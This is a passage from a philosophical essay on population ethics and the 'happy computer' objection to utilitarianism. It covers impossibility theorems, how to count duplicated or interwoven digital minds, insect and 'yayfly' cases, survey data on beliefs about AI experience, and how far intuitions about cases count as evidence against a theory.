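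Lohmar rejects the claim by imagining a species that is to us as we are to those creatures. Suppose we can save either one member of this species, which gains a million times as much as any human could, or a billion humans. The humans would gain about a thousand times as much in total. But each human's gain is tiny compared with the other creature's, so the claim implies that we should save the one creature, however many humans we could save instead. Few people will accept this. Unlike Nozick's utility monster, the creature doesn't gain more than everyone else together.

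Someone could still hold that no number of headaches outweighs a life, and Lohmar offers a separate principle that allows for this view. A headache is a minor setback in a life that contains much else, whereas 0.001 might be all the good that a program can ever have. If that difference matters, the programs' happiness isn't irrelevant just because it is small on a human scale.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

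Perhaps there is a cleverer way to rank populations that nobody has thought of yet. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that certain hopes for such a ranking can't all come true. He lists five conditions. Roughly, they are:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then it is the better population.
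- A slight gain for one individual does not justify reducing a large enough number of excellent lives to barely good ones.
- It is worth making one individual slightly worse off to raise enough others from a much lower level to hers.
- There is some number of bad lives so awful that adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many good lives there are.
- Whatever lives already exist, it is at least as good to add some number of excellent lives as to add some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

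Most people will accept each condition on its own, but Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five, even if it leaves some populations unranked. Any theory of population must therefore violate at least one.

Total utilitarianism violates the last condition, and the result is worse than the repugnant conclusion. If ten billion people in torment at −80 replace the ten billion people with excellent lives at 80, adding more than 1.6 × 10^15 programs at 0.001 makes the total higher than it was originally. Arrhenius calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He points out that someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

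The average, critical-level and variable-value formulas above violate the condition about awful lives. For any number of tormented agents, each formula implies that adding them to some populations would be better than adding a large enough number of slightly happy programs.

A critic of total utilitarianism can't reply that a sensible theory would avoid such results. But the theorem doesn't show that all the results are equally bad, and some philosophers are happy to give up one of its conditions. An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering rejects an assumption in most of Arrhenius's theorems, that improving some people's already good lives can compensate for someone else's misery. Its author thinks such trades are immoral, so the theorems don't trouble him.

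People who think that no amount of a lesser good, such as muzak, is worth a higher one, such as Mozart, have another reply to Arrhenius's theorems. According to *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, each theorem assumes that a finite number of slight losses can turn a very good life into a very bad one. Someone who denies this can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions. But the paper reworks the theorems for choices under risk, in which an act might lead to any of several populations, and denying the assumption doesn't avoid these new versions. All real choices about population involve such risk, because nobody can be certain which lives an act will bring about.

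Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, observe that the problem also arises for every other moral theory on which welfare matters, at least when other things are equal. But non-utilitarians, unlike utilitarians, can accept that a world of slightly happy programs would be better and still deny that anyone may take a person's heating to bring it about.

### Do two identical runs contain twice the happiness?

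So far each program has counted as one happy mind, but it isn't obvious how many happy minds a computer holds. Suppose two computers run the same program from the same starting point and go through exactly the same steps. If one run contains a happy experience, do the two runs contain two happy experiences or only one?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states produce twice as much experience as one, whether or not they count as two persons. He calls this view Duplication and its denial Unification. His main argument is that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so pain would be no reason not to make the copy. It seems absurd that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of her brain exists elsewhere.

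Such copies may really exist. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks the evidence suggests, chance has almost certainly already produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nothing we do could then cause any new pain or pleasure. Our brains might produce experiences at 10:32 tonight and stop at 10:34, because a brain in another galaxy had already been through the states ours enter from then on.

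Bostrom also argues that scientific evidence depends on counting identical experiences separately. In an infinite universe, some unlucky observers will measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 3.1 degrees above absolute zero, even if it is really 2.7. We trust our measurement of 2.7 because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, right and wrong measurements would be equally common, and our measurement would not be evidence of the true temperature.

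The philosopher Arnold Zuboff holds the opposing view. He imagines two identical brains on an operating table, receiving the same signals. Surgeons swap matching parts of the brains, one small pair at a time, until all the matter has changed sides. If you were one of the brains, you never moved across the table, yet by the end you are on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along, and ultimately that all conscious life belongs to a single person. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where a person is, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout the operation, whichever brain we call yours.

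His argument about pain is persuasive, but intuitions about pleasure are less firm. Many people who would be horrified by a million copies of one agony feel that a million copies of one pleasant afternoon add very little. Both reactions are hard to defend with a rule for counting, because if copying a pain makes more pain, copying a pleasure should make more pleasure. Unification also gives small differences too much weight. If the programmer moved one piece of food on the second computer's grid, the agents there would have slightly different experiences, and all their happiness would then count.

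An infinite universe is a problem for the total utilitarian even if Bostrom is right. The sum of happiness may already be infinite, and a new program wouldn't make it any larger. She would have to judge acts by the difference they make nearby instead of by the total for the universe.

### Splitting one computer into two

If two computers hold two minds, there should be some point at which one computer becomes two. Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. He imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire, replaces it with a thin sheet of insulation, and then pulls the two halves apart. The imaginary plane can't change anything, and the halves are already working independently by the time they separate, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have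 flowed around through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves could carry out different calculations if they received different inputs.

This is the same appeal to what *would* have happened that Chalmers used against the rock. It also limits what counts as a copy. According to Bostrom, a computer that does every elementary operation twice and immediately merges the results is still running one program, because no single operation is complex enough to produce an experience. If the two sets of operations stay separate for long enough, a second stream of experience begins to appear.

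Without some requirement of independence, someone could claim that a finite computer contains infinitely many happy minds. They could draw a plane through the wires at every height, one for each real number between 0 and 1. The current below each plane follows the same pattern as the current in the whole wire. If each lower portion counts as a separate run, there are as many minds as real numbers, which is an uncountable infinity. Their happiness would outweigh that of any finite population of people, even at 0.001 each. Because copper consists of atoms, many of the planes mark off the same lump of metal, so the number of different lumps is finite. But it is still vast, and the programmer could increase it by using thicker wire. Bostrom's account avoids this result because the portions overlap and cannot calculate anything independently.

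Bostrom's account also has a strange result: a computer might contain 0.85 of a mind. Suppose a computer's parts give the right output only with a certain probability, and by luck they all do so throughout a run. Bostrom thinks there is no sharp line between parts reliable enough to run a program and parts that merely imitate one by accident, so he concludes that the amount of experience varies smoothly with the parts' reliability. The experience would feel exactly the same to whoever had it, but there would be less of it, as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

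If the 8 × 10^14 programs ran on such computers, their total would fall by 15% to 6.8 × 10^11, and the people's world would be better. A utilitarian might then need to know the computers' error rates before choosing between humanity and the programs. One can avoid fractions by saying that it is indeterminate whether the program runs, but then it is also indeterminate which world is better.

### The sum depends on the counting rule

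Computers that run language models raise the problem in practice, because they often interweave the calculations for many conversations on the same cluster of chips. If each conversation would be conscious when run alone, the cluster might be able to hold many interwoven minds, or it might hold one at most. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

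Suppose a programmer starts 10^15 runs, each with a welfare of 0.001 if it counts as a mind. The runs come in groups of ten identical runs, and each cluster of chips interweaves a thousand runs. If a whole cluster holds only one mind, suppose that mind also has a welfare of 0.001.

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds | Total welfare | Better than ten billion people at 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
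| Every run | 10^15 | 10^12 | Yes |
| Every set of identical runs | 10^14 | 10^11 | No |
| Every cluster of chips | 10^12 | 10^9 | No |

The electricity, the code and the behaviour of the programs are the same in every row. We must also choose how to measure the length of an experience. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether to use clock time or how long the experience seems to last. For programs that think a thousand times faster than we do, the answer could change each total by a factor of a thousand.

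Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, distinguishes four things a forecaster might want to measure: the number of individuals, the amount of computation, the importance of their welfare, and their influence on society. These need not rise together, since one mind may use a lot of computation and have little welfare. He mostly counts individuals by the roles they play for users. If one model on one cluster provides a hundred people with virtual friends, he counts a hundred minds.

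By this method there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though Shiller's uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In his middle scenarios, most are companions, assistants and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many people want them. Unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of minds, including participants in simulations, affect the overall average much more than the middle scenarios do. He doesn't expect computing power to be the main limit on the number of minds.

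A utilitarian can't put these figures directly into a sum of welfare. Shiller calls a system a digital mind because of outward traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether it feels anything. For some purposes he scores each of five traits from 1 to 3, adds the scores and squares the total, so results range from 25 to 225. If we treated these results as amounts of welfare, nine systems that barely showed any of the traits would matter as much as one that showed them all. Shiller uses them only to compare how mind-like systems appear.

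### The rebugnant conclusion

The small minds could also be insects. Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the result that we should create a large population of insects instead of a small population of humans if the insects would have more happiness in total. The same reasoning can favour microbes over insects, or simple AI systems over both.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory. They could avoid it by denying that pleasure is the only good, that we should add it up, or that we must produce as much of it as possible, but he thinks giving up any of these claims would be worse. He also doubts that we can judge the matter fairly. A much larger population of much smaller beings would see a world of humans as one run for utility monsters, while a few beings much larger than us would see it as a repugnant crowd of tiny lives.

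He thinks that in practice utilitarians can usually put humans first for now, for the same reasons as with microbes: we know much better how to help people, and people may later secure good lives for vast numbers of other beings. Many insects also have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die soon after hatching, so creating more insects might create more suffering than joy.

Sebo suggests that a warmer climate might favour small animals, and that if their lives were good on balance, climate change could increase total happiness for a time. Utilitarians could still oppose climate change because it might threaten human survival, but on that argument, people matter largely for what they can do for their successors. Those successors might be artificial minds in large solar-powered networks, which Sebo thinks could be more numerous and happier than any biological population.

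The practical limits Sebo describes also apply less strongly to programs than to insects. A programmer who understood happiness could design programs that don't die early, and wouldn't need to keep humans around once the programs could maintain themselves. Sebo thinks utilitarians should respect rights and relationships in ordinary decisions, and he doesn't expect them to face a pure choice between humans and bugs any time soon.

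### Insects bred for joy

In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel (2025) uses the same result as a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism. His example comes from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which a scientist breeds gnats called yayflies. The larvae eat kelp. The adults have no mouths and can't look for food or avoid predators. They lay their eggs and spend a few hours flying towards the horizon in extreme joy, which destroys their brains just as they die. The scientist's system could produce billions of them a day for ever.

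Even someone who doubts that insects feel anything may have to fund the yayflies. Schwitzgebel assumes a 0.1% chance that they are sentient, and supposes that a sentient yayfly has a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime. The cost of supporting one person for a day would produce a hundred million of them. Over a human life, which he rounds up to 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes

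Schwitzgebel mistakenly gives the answer as a thousand, but this doesn't affect his argument, because the correct figure is also far more than one. The chance that yayflies are sentient is much higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's bugging, so a reader who ignores only tiny probabilities can't dismiss the yayflies.

One of Beauman's characters proposes to model a yayfly on a computer instead, and to change a variable to make its pleasure 10^48 times as intense. That would supposedly make up for all past suffering. This is the label-only version again, unless the variable really controls how much pleasure there is. The insects are a more serious challenge, because their joy comes from a nervous system and how many there are doesn't depend on what anyone writes in a program.

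An anonymous reader of Schwitzgebel's post replied that rejecting classical utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the yayflies. Many people hold the weaker view that promoting general welfare is deeply important and should be among our central projects, which Chappell calls beneficentrism. If pleasure is part of welfare and more welfare is better, they too have a strong reason to breed yayflies. The reader is right about that, but someone with the weaker view can weigh this reason against reasons that don't depend on welfare, which a classical utilitarian can't do. She might think that people have a right to support, or that a world without art or friendship would lack things that matter.

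Another reader, Gabriel Vasquez-Peterson, compared the case to the worry that enough mild headaches could outweigh an hour of torture. He asked how the case would change if benefits added up only partly or only to a limit. Such views could protect people from the yayflies, but they again imply that we must abandon any number of humans for a superior species, or that a good data centre becomes bad when copied often enough.

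Sebo and Schwitzgebel agree about what classical utilitarianism implies, but disagree about whether this should change our view of insects or our view of the theory. Unlike the slightly happy programs' pleasure, the yayfly's joy is intense while it lasts, so the problem isn't weak experience. Its life seems to lack everything except pleasure, which suggests that some of the unease is about hedonism rather than about adding up many small lives.

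### Pleasure without happy lives

Hedonists can't assume that the best future would contain lives at all, because the pleasure that takes the least computation to produce may not resemble a life. Utilitarians nonetheless often describe the best future as one with as many happy lives as possible.

Suppose a simulated woman reaches the top of a mountain after a hard climb and is delighted by the view. Simulating the whole climb might take a thousand times as much computing as simulating the minute at the top. If the programmer can start her at the summit with the feelings of someone who has just climbed it, he can run that minute a thousand times with the same electricity. She never makes a plan, learns anything or remembers yesterday. Giving her company may also take too much computing. If a hundred agents each keep a picture of every other agent's mind, the computer has to store 9,900 pictures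 that solitary agents wouldn't need. Friendship would have to add enough pleasure to justify the extra storage.

The best use of the computer also depends on whether identical experiences count more than once. If they count only once, a second run of the minute at the summit adds nothing, and the programmer needs to vary the view. If every run counts, it may be best to repeat the most efficient minute forever.

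A hedonist could reply that pleasure may require memory, expectations and a sense of oneself, so that only something like a person can have it. That might be true, but it would be lucky if the pleasures that take the fewest resources to produce were found only in lives we already admire. The reply also makes her view of the future depend on how minds work. If she would think the repeated minute a poor substitute for human lives even if it contained more pleasure, then she values something besides pleasure.

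She could count pleasure only when it is part of a life. That would rule out the endless summit, but she would have to explain why the surrounding life matters. If she says that plans, knowledge and friendships are good in themselves, she has moved to an objective-list view. If she says only that lives with these things usually contain more pleasure, she has no reason to prefer them when they don't.

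A preference view doesn't guarantee lasting lives either. A programmer could keep making minds like the one that wants only fourteen stars, give them no wish to continue existing, and delete each one as soon as it was satisfied. This would satisfy many preferences, but none of the minds would have a past or hopes for a future.

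## What people react to when the case seems absurd

People may call the happy computer absurd for different reasons. Some think that a program can't feel anything, while others accept that it feels happy but think its happiness has no value. Both groups can agree with line 5 of the objection, that sacrificing human wellbeing to serve the computer is absurd, but only the second group's view conflicts with utilitarianism.

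### Five things "absurd" can mean

A reader who finds it absurd to give the tenant's electricity to the computer might have any of these thoughts:

- The program feels nothing.
- The program feels happy, but that kind of happiness has no value.
- Its happiness has value, but human claims come first.
- The numbers are too large to grasp.
- Nobody could know whether the program is happy.

Only two of the thoughts that make the case seem absurd directly contradict what a hedonistic utilitarian says about value. One is that felt happiness can be worthless, which would make hedonism false. The other is that human claims come first whatever the amounts, which would mean that equal welfare doesn't count equally. A utilitarian can agree that the program feels nothing, or that nobody could know whether it does. She can also admit that she can't picture a trillion agents, since a sum can be right even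 if nobody can picture it.

Someone may also understand that a thousand agents gain 0.2 units each and still deny that such small gains can together outweigh a night in the cold. This is an objection to aggregation, not a failure to grasp the number, and it would be just as strong if the gains went to a thousand people.

By choosing a version of the case and adjusting the details, a critic can rule out some of the five thoughts:

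| What the critic describes | What could still make it seem absurd |
|---|---|
| Label-only version | Any of the five, but lack of feeling is enough by itself |
| Learning version | Any of the five, with more room for doubt about what anyone could know |
| Stipulated version: a trillion agents against the tenant | Worthless happiness, human priority or large numbers |
| Stipulated version: one agent gains 200 units and the tenant loses 100 | Worthless happiness or human priority |
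| Stipulated version: one agent, and nobody else can use the electricity | Worthless happiness |

The thought experiment has to describe a single agent that is already running. Otherwise, a reader who values the agent's happiness may still find the case absurd, only because they doubt that we have a reason to create new beings.

### Doubts about feeling

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. It defined "subjective experience" as having one's own point of view, with experiences such as seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that AI systems already had it, and the median member of the public gave 5%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%.

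Most people don't rule out feeling in a computer, but they doubt that any computer has it yet. They would presumably give the agents on the grid a much lower chance of having feelings than the most advanced AI systems of 2024. A majority of the public also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, and the agents can do nothing close to that work. Disbelief in the program's feelings therefore probably explains much of the reaction to the label-only and learning versions.

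Researchers and the public were both unsure whether we could recognise subjective experience in an AI system, with a median probability of 60% in each group. Before giving a system any moral consideration, the median researcher wanted to be 65% confident that it had subjective experience, and the median member of the public 67%. A utilitarian who multiplies welfare by its probability can't wait for that much confidence, because even a 10% chance of a great deal of welfare counts for a lot. So someone who dismisses the program because nobody could know whether it is happy may disagree with her about risk rather than about the value of happiness. But the answer scale labelled 65% "moderately confident", so some people may have chosen the words rather than the number.

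Other questions in the survey come closer to the stipulated version. Dreksler and colleagues asked how we should treat AI systems if we were confident they had subjective experience. The public and the researchers were each divided on whether to protect the systems' welfare for its own sake, and both groups supported protecting them much less than protecting animals or the environment. Only 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers agreed with giving them computing rights, which included access to energy.

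Disbelief can't easily explain these answers, but people could have had reasons other than thinking that a computer's happiness is worthless or that humans come first. A system could have subjective experience without being happy, like Chalmers's Vulcans. 59% of the public thought that AI systems with subjective experience were more dangerous to humanity than those without it, so some people may have refused them energy out of fear. The questions also didn't set a system's happiness against a particular person's loss.

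### Whether happiness is enough

In one of nine experiments reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how adding one more person would change the world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone with the greatest happiness imaginable and 3.08 for adding someone with the worst suffering. On average, participants thought the happy person would improve the world about as much as the suffering person would worsen it.

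Another experiment, with 369 people, had the same result. Adding a single happy person to an empty world raised its rating to 5.64. Participants apparently valued this person's happiness even though nobody else existed to benefit from it. They also seem to have rejected the asymmetry between creating happy beings and creating miserable ones, at least when judging which world is better.

This is some evidence against the idea that most people find happiness worthless by itself. But the participants read about a person with "a life full of bliss and joy", and probably imagined many other parts of a human life too. A program that felt bliss and did nothing else might get a lower rating. Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, calls it a strong start but wants follow-up work before anyone draws confident conclusions about people's intuitions in general.

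Psychologists have also tested Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user a maximally happy simulated life. Caviola and Greene report in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that most people say they would choose real life. But when researchers asked people to assume they were already in the machine and life outside would be different or worse, most preferred to stay. The agents on the grid have no life outside it, so the question about staying is closer to their situation.

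People also report valuing beauty, complexity, biodiversity and wisdom as ends in themselves. Someone with these values could refuse to trade the human world for a computer full of bliss and still think the bliss has value.

### Trouble with large numbers

According to Caviola and Greene, saving 1,000 lives feels about as good as saving ten. In a study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay roughly as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000.

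In *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, Baron (1997) suggests that people often judge how important a kind of good is and ignore how much of it there is. Alternatively, they may pay for the warm glow of taking part, or have a fixed budget for each cause. In *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, Baron and Greene (1996) ran 11 experiments whose results mostly conflicted with these two alternatives. If Baron is right, a reader who considers happiness in a computer unimportant may react in the same way to a thousand agents and to a trillion. This doesn't affect how the reader judges the tenant, who is a single person and easy to picture.

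Many people don't work out totals. In an experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked about half of their 825 participants to choose between civilisations such as 4,000 people with a happiness of 60 and 6,000 people with a happiness of 40. The total is 240,000 either way, but these participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation. Only 35% of them calculated its total correctly. Those who got all the check questions right had the same preference, though, so arithmetic mistakes can't fully explain it. Participants seem to have cared about the average for its own sake.

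In a further experiment, participants preferred 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 people at 100. But they preferred the same 1,000 people to a billion people at 50, who have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. When the researchers told people to think long and hard, their answers moved towards favouring the larger total. In the comparison with the billion people, the average rose from 2.91 to 3.55, where 4 meant the two civilisations were equally good. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably also reject an enormous population at 1, which would be much closer to the world of slightly happy programs, but they didn't test it.

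A different mistake may explain why a single enormously happy program seems absurd. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, asked people to judge distributions of money or years of life. They valued an extra amount less when it went to someone who already had a lot, which is sensible because a rich person gains less from a dollar. They also rated how good each outcome was for the individual, and then judged distributions of these ratings. They discounted high ratings in the same way, even though the ratings already accounted for the rich person's smaller gain.

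Greene and Baron argue that people take a reasonable rule about goods, that each extra unit matters less the more you have, and apply it to well-being itself. This may account for one classic objection to utilitarianism. Someone who makes this mistake treats the program's thousandth unit of happiness like a millionaire's extra dollar, although each unit is by definition an equal gain. Prioritarians deliberately give less weight to gains at high levels of welfare, so not everyone who discounts them is confused. But people in one of the experiments were also risk-averse about units of well-being, as they are about money, which suggests that concern for the badly off isn't the only cause.

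The same habit can't explain the reaction to vast numbers of slightly happy programs, because it favours the programs. Suppose a reader counts the square root of each individual's welfare. Ten billion people at 80 then count for about 9 × 10^10, while the 8 × 10^14 programs at 0.001, which have the same total welfare, count for about 2.5 × 10^13. By this count, the programs' world is about 280 times better.

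### Putting humans first

According to Caviola and Greene, people give humans a higher moral status than animals even when the animals have equal or greater mental capacities. This tendency is weaker in young children than in adults. People also favour their own group even when researchers group them by something as trivial as colour preference. It would be surprising if people were more impartial towards programs.

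Still, someone can object to turning off the tenant's heating without ranking humans above programs. In a study that Caviola and Greene describe, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man's body stops it. 59% of participants approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trap door onto the track, but only 31% approved of pushing him by hand. Everyone in danger was human in both cases, so the difference came from how the harm happened. To test whether people put humans first, a critic should therefore ask about electricity that doesn't yet belong to anyone.

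Replacing the agents with people would also help. If it still seems absurd to leave the tenant cold so that a thousand strangers can gain 0.2 units each, the reaction doesn't depend on the agents being computers. Caviola and Greene say it is an open question how many people think small gains for many can't outweigh a large loss for one.

### Accepting that the program is happy

The stipulated version tests utilitarianism only if readers judge the case as the critic describes it. Caviola and colleagues found that people don't always do this, even when the case concerns ordinary humans.

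In one experiment, 278 people accepted that the happy and unhappy experiences in an imaginary world were equally intense. When the researchers asked them afterwards what they had assumed, only 83% said the intensities were equal. On average, participants thought that about 61% of the people, or of each person's time, would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. Excluding the participants who had assumed something else didn't change this result.

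Misunderstanding the happiness scale could distort people's reactions more. In the experiment that compared 1,000 very happy people with larger populations, the instructions explained that someone at 0 felt neither good nor bad. Of the 622 people recruited, 159 got this wrong on a later check, including 96 who thought that someone at 0 would be extremely unhappy. A reader who makes the same mistake about programs at 0.001 will picture a world of misery and be right to reject it.

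Readers can also react to a problem that the story has ruled out. In an experiment with 789 people, participants preferred a population of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but preferred a billion to ten billion. The researchers had told them that there were plenty of planets and no overpopulation, and had excluded anyone who didn't accept this. Several still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. In the happy-computer case, a reader might similarly worry that the programmer is lying, or that the tenant will be the first of many.

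Readers probably find it harder to accept that a simple program is happy, and any remaining doubt can change their answer. Suppose a reader agrees that the agents gain 200 units but reacts as if this had only a 5% chance of being true. The agents' expected gain is then 10, which is less than the tenant's loss of 100. If she sides with the tenant, she is answering as a utilitarian should, but about a different case. The critic could raise the agents' gain to 20,000, so that even 5% of it outweighs the tenant's loss, but that number may be too large for her to grasp.

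A more vivid story might work better than a larger number. Readers of Lem's tale easily share Klapaucius's horror at what the king may do to the people in the box, even though those people are only electrons. But Lem's subjects behave like humans. If the critic gives the agents jokes, friendships and plans, readers may start to value those things, and then they won't be reacting to happiness alone.

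One way to check whether readers doubt that a program can feel is to change the happiness to agony. If they would give up some heating to relieve a suffering program that nobody could switch off, they must be able to accept that a program feels something. If they would give up nothing for an equally simple program's happiness, disbelief no longer explains their reaction well, although they may think that suffering matters more.

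A philosopher can still work out what utilitarianism implies about a happy program, since that depends on the theory and not on anyone's imagination. The difficulty is with line 5, because a sense of absurdity counts against what the theory implies only if it is a reaction to a happy program.

### An experiment on the case itself

None of these studies tested the happy-computer case. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to read the label-only, learning or stipulated version. Some readers of the stipulated version would read about programs, and others about animals or distant strangers with the same gains. The researchers would also vary whether one individual gains 200 units or a thousand gain 0.2 each, and whether the tenant loses anything.

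Participants would answer two questions, which outcome is better and whether anyone should turn off the heating. As Caviola and colleagues point out, people can think one outcome is better than another without thinking that anyone has to bring it about. Participants would then say how likely it had seemed to them, when they answered, that the program felt anything.

People who fully believed the program was happy might still choose the tenant, for different reasons. If they would give the electricity to a thousand strangers who gained as much as the program, they would be favoring humans over programs. If they chose the tenant over the thousand strangers too, but not over one stranger who gained 200 units, they would be objecting to adding up small gains. If they saw no value in running an existing program even when it took nothing from anyone, they would be denying that its happiness was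 worth having.

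## Whether the reaction is evidence against utilitarianism

Suppose a reader believes that the program is happy, understands the numbers, and still finds it absurd to turn off the tenant's heating. The critic concludes from this reaction that utilitarianism is false (the step from line 5 to line 6 of the objection). A utilitarian can answer that people have found many true things absurd. To decide between them, we need to know how far a judgement about one case can count against a general theory.

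### Testing a theory against cases

Critics of utilitarianism have long used cases this way. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer recalls H. J. McCloskey's example of a sheriff who can stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism apparently implies that he should frame the man, but most people think he shouldn't. Singer points out that this kind of argument works only while nobody challenges the judgement about the case.

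John Rawls turned the practice into a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Its goal is reflective equilibrium, where our moral principles and our judgements about cases fit one another. We start with both, look for conflicts, and revise whichever we are less willing to keep. Scientists similarly keep a good theory despite a few odd measurements. Suppose someone believes that welfare counts equally wherever it occurs, and also that nobody should go cold for the sake of a program. They must give up one of these beliefs or reject an assumption that connects them, such as that programs can have welfare.

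A utilitarian who dismisses judgements about cases as gut feelings still needs some intuitions of her own. *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, by the pro-utilitarian blogger Bentham's bulldog, quotes a dilemma from the philosopher Michael Huemer. If intuition can't justify beliefs, the utilitarian has no reason to think that enjoyment is better than suffering, or that we should care about anyone but ourselves. If it can, the many intuitive counterexamples to utilitarianism count against her view.

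Singer's best-known argument also starts from a case. As *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out, he supports a general duty to prevent bad things by appealing to our judgement about the drowning child. If judgements about cases were worthless, his argument would lose that support.

### Putting numbers on the reaction

How much the reaction should lower someone's confidence depends on how much likelier it is if the theory is false than if it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the answer most simply in odds:

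new odds = old odds × (chance of the reaction if the theory is true ÷ chance of the reaction if it is false)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that classical utilitarianism is true. If she has a 0.3 chance of finding the happy-computer case absurd when the theory is true and a 0.9 chance when it is false, finding it absurd changes the odds to 1 to 3, and her confidence falls from 50% to 25%. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.9, the odds become 8 to 9, and her confidence falls only to 47%. Her reaction is then very weak evidence against the theory, because she would probably have found the case absurd even if the theory were true.

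Nobody can measure these chances, because we can't compare people's reactions in a world where utilitarianism is true with their reactions in a world where it is false. But what we know about the causes of the reaction allows some rough guesses:

| What the reader finds absurd | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the label-only program | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
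| Serving the learning agents | 0.85 | 0.9 | 49% |
| Stipulated version: putting a trillion agents before the tenant | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Stipulated version: putting one agent's gain of 200 before the tenant's loss of 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Stipulated version: valuing one agent's happiness when nobody else can use the electricity | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

Utilitarians and their critics agree that serving the label-only program is absurd, so that reaction is not evidence for or against utilitarianism. In the next three rows, the reaction could come from disbelief, large numbers or a preference for humans, even if utilitarianism were true. The reaction is stronger evidence against utilitarianism when the critic's story rules out more of these causes.

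In the last case, nobody loses anything. Few people who fully believed in the agent's happiness would see no value in it, even if utilitarianism were false for some other reason, such as the importance of keeping promises. But this reaction is also harder to explain as a mistake if utilitarianism is true. Its chances are 0.1 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false, which have the same effect on a reader's confidence as 0.3 and 0.9 because only the ratio matters. A reader who sees value in the agent's happiness should become slightly more confident in utilitarianism. The chances of that response are 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.7 if it is false, so her confidence rises from 50% to 56%.

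The result also depends on how confident the reader was in utilitarianism to begin with. If she was 90% confident, a ratio of 8 to 9 leaves her at 89%, and even a ratio of 1 to 3 leaves her at 75%. A convinced utilitarian can therefore accept the case as evidence against utilitarianism and remain a utilitarian.

Huemer objects to the number of counterexamples to utilitarianism. Ten independent reactions, each 8/9 as likely if utilitarianism is true as if it is false, would lower a reader's confidence in it from 50% to about 24%. But the happy computer, the utility monster and the world of slightly happy programs all involve caring about strange beings whose happiness is hard to picture. If one bias explains our reactions to all three, the second and third reactions add little evidence to the first.

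The philosopher Moti Mizrahi makes a related point without numbers. He argues that a counterexample shows only that either the theory is false or we are wrong to assume that judging hypothetical cases is a good way to find out the truth. The happy-computer objection also assumes that readers are judging the case the critic described.

Bentham's bulldog goes further, arguing that since people have tolerated slavery and torture, we should expect the true moral theory to seem wrong in many cases, so utilitarianism's conflicts with intuition might even count in its favour. Suppose intuition is right about cases like this one with probability r. The probability that intuition conflicts with utilitarianism is then 1 − r if utilitarianism is right about the case, and r if it is wrong. With r at 0.7, a conflict lowers confidence in utilitarianism from 50% to 30%. A conflict raises confidence only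 if r is below 0.5, in which case we would do better to believe the opposite of whatever seems right. The tolerance of slavery shows that intuitions can be terrible, but not that they are wrong more than half the time.

He also compares utilitarianism to economics, which has surprising conclusions such as that rent control causes shortages. Economists can test that claim in cities that have rent control, but nobody can test whether a program's happiness matters by running the program. His better evidence is that Jeremy Bentham supported legalising homosexuality in the late 1700s and John Stuart Mill supported women's suffrage in Parliament. We count these as successes because we now think Bentham and Mill were right, so the argument still relies on moral judgement. But it gives us some reason to be suspicious when nearly everyone dismisses the interests of an unfamiliar group.

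### Explaining the reaction away

Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Some philosophers proposed that pushing is wrong because it uses the stranger as a means. Singer describes a case that counts against this proposal, in which the side track loops back towards the five and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large stranger lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley uses him as a means too, yet most people think it would be right.

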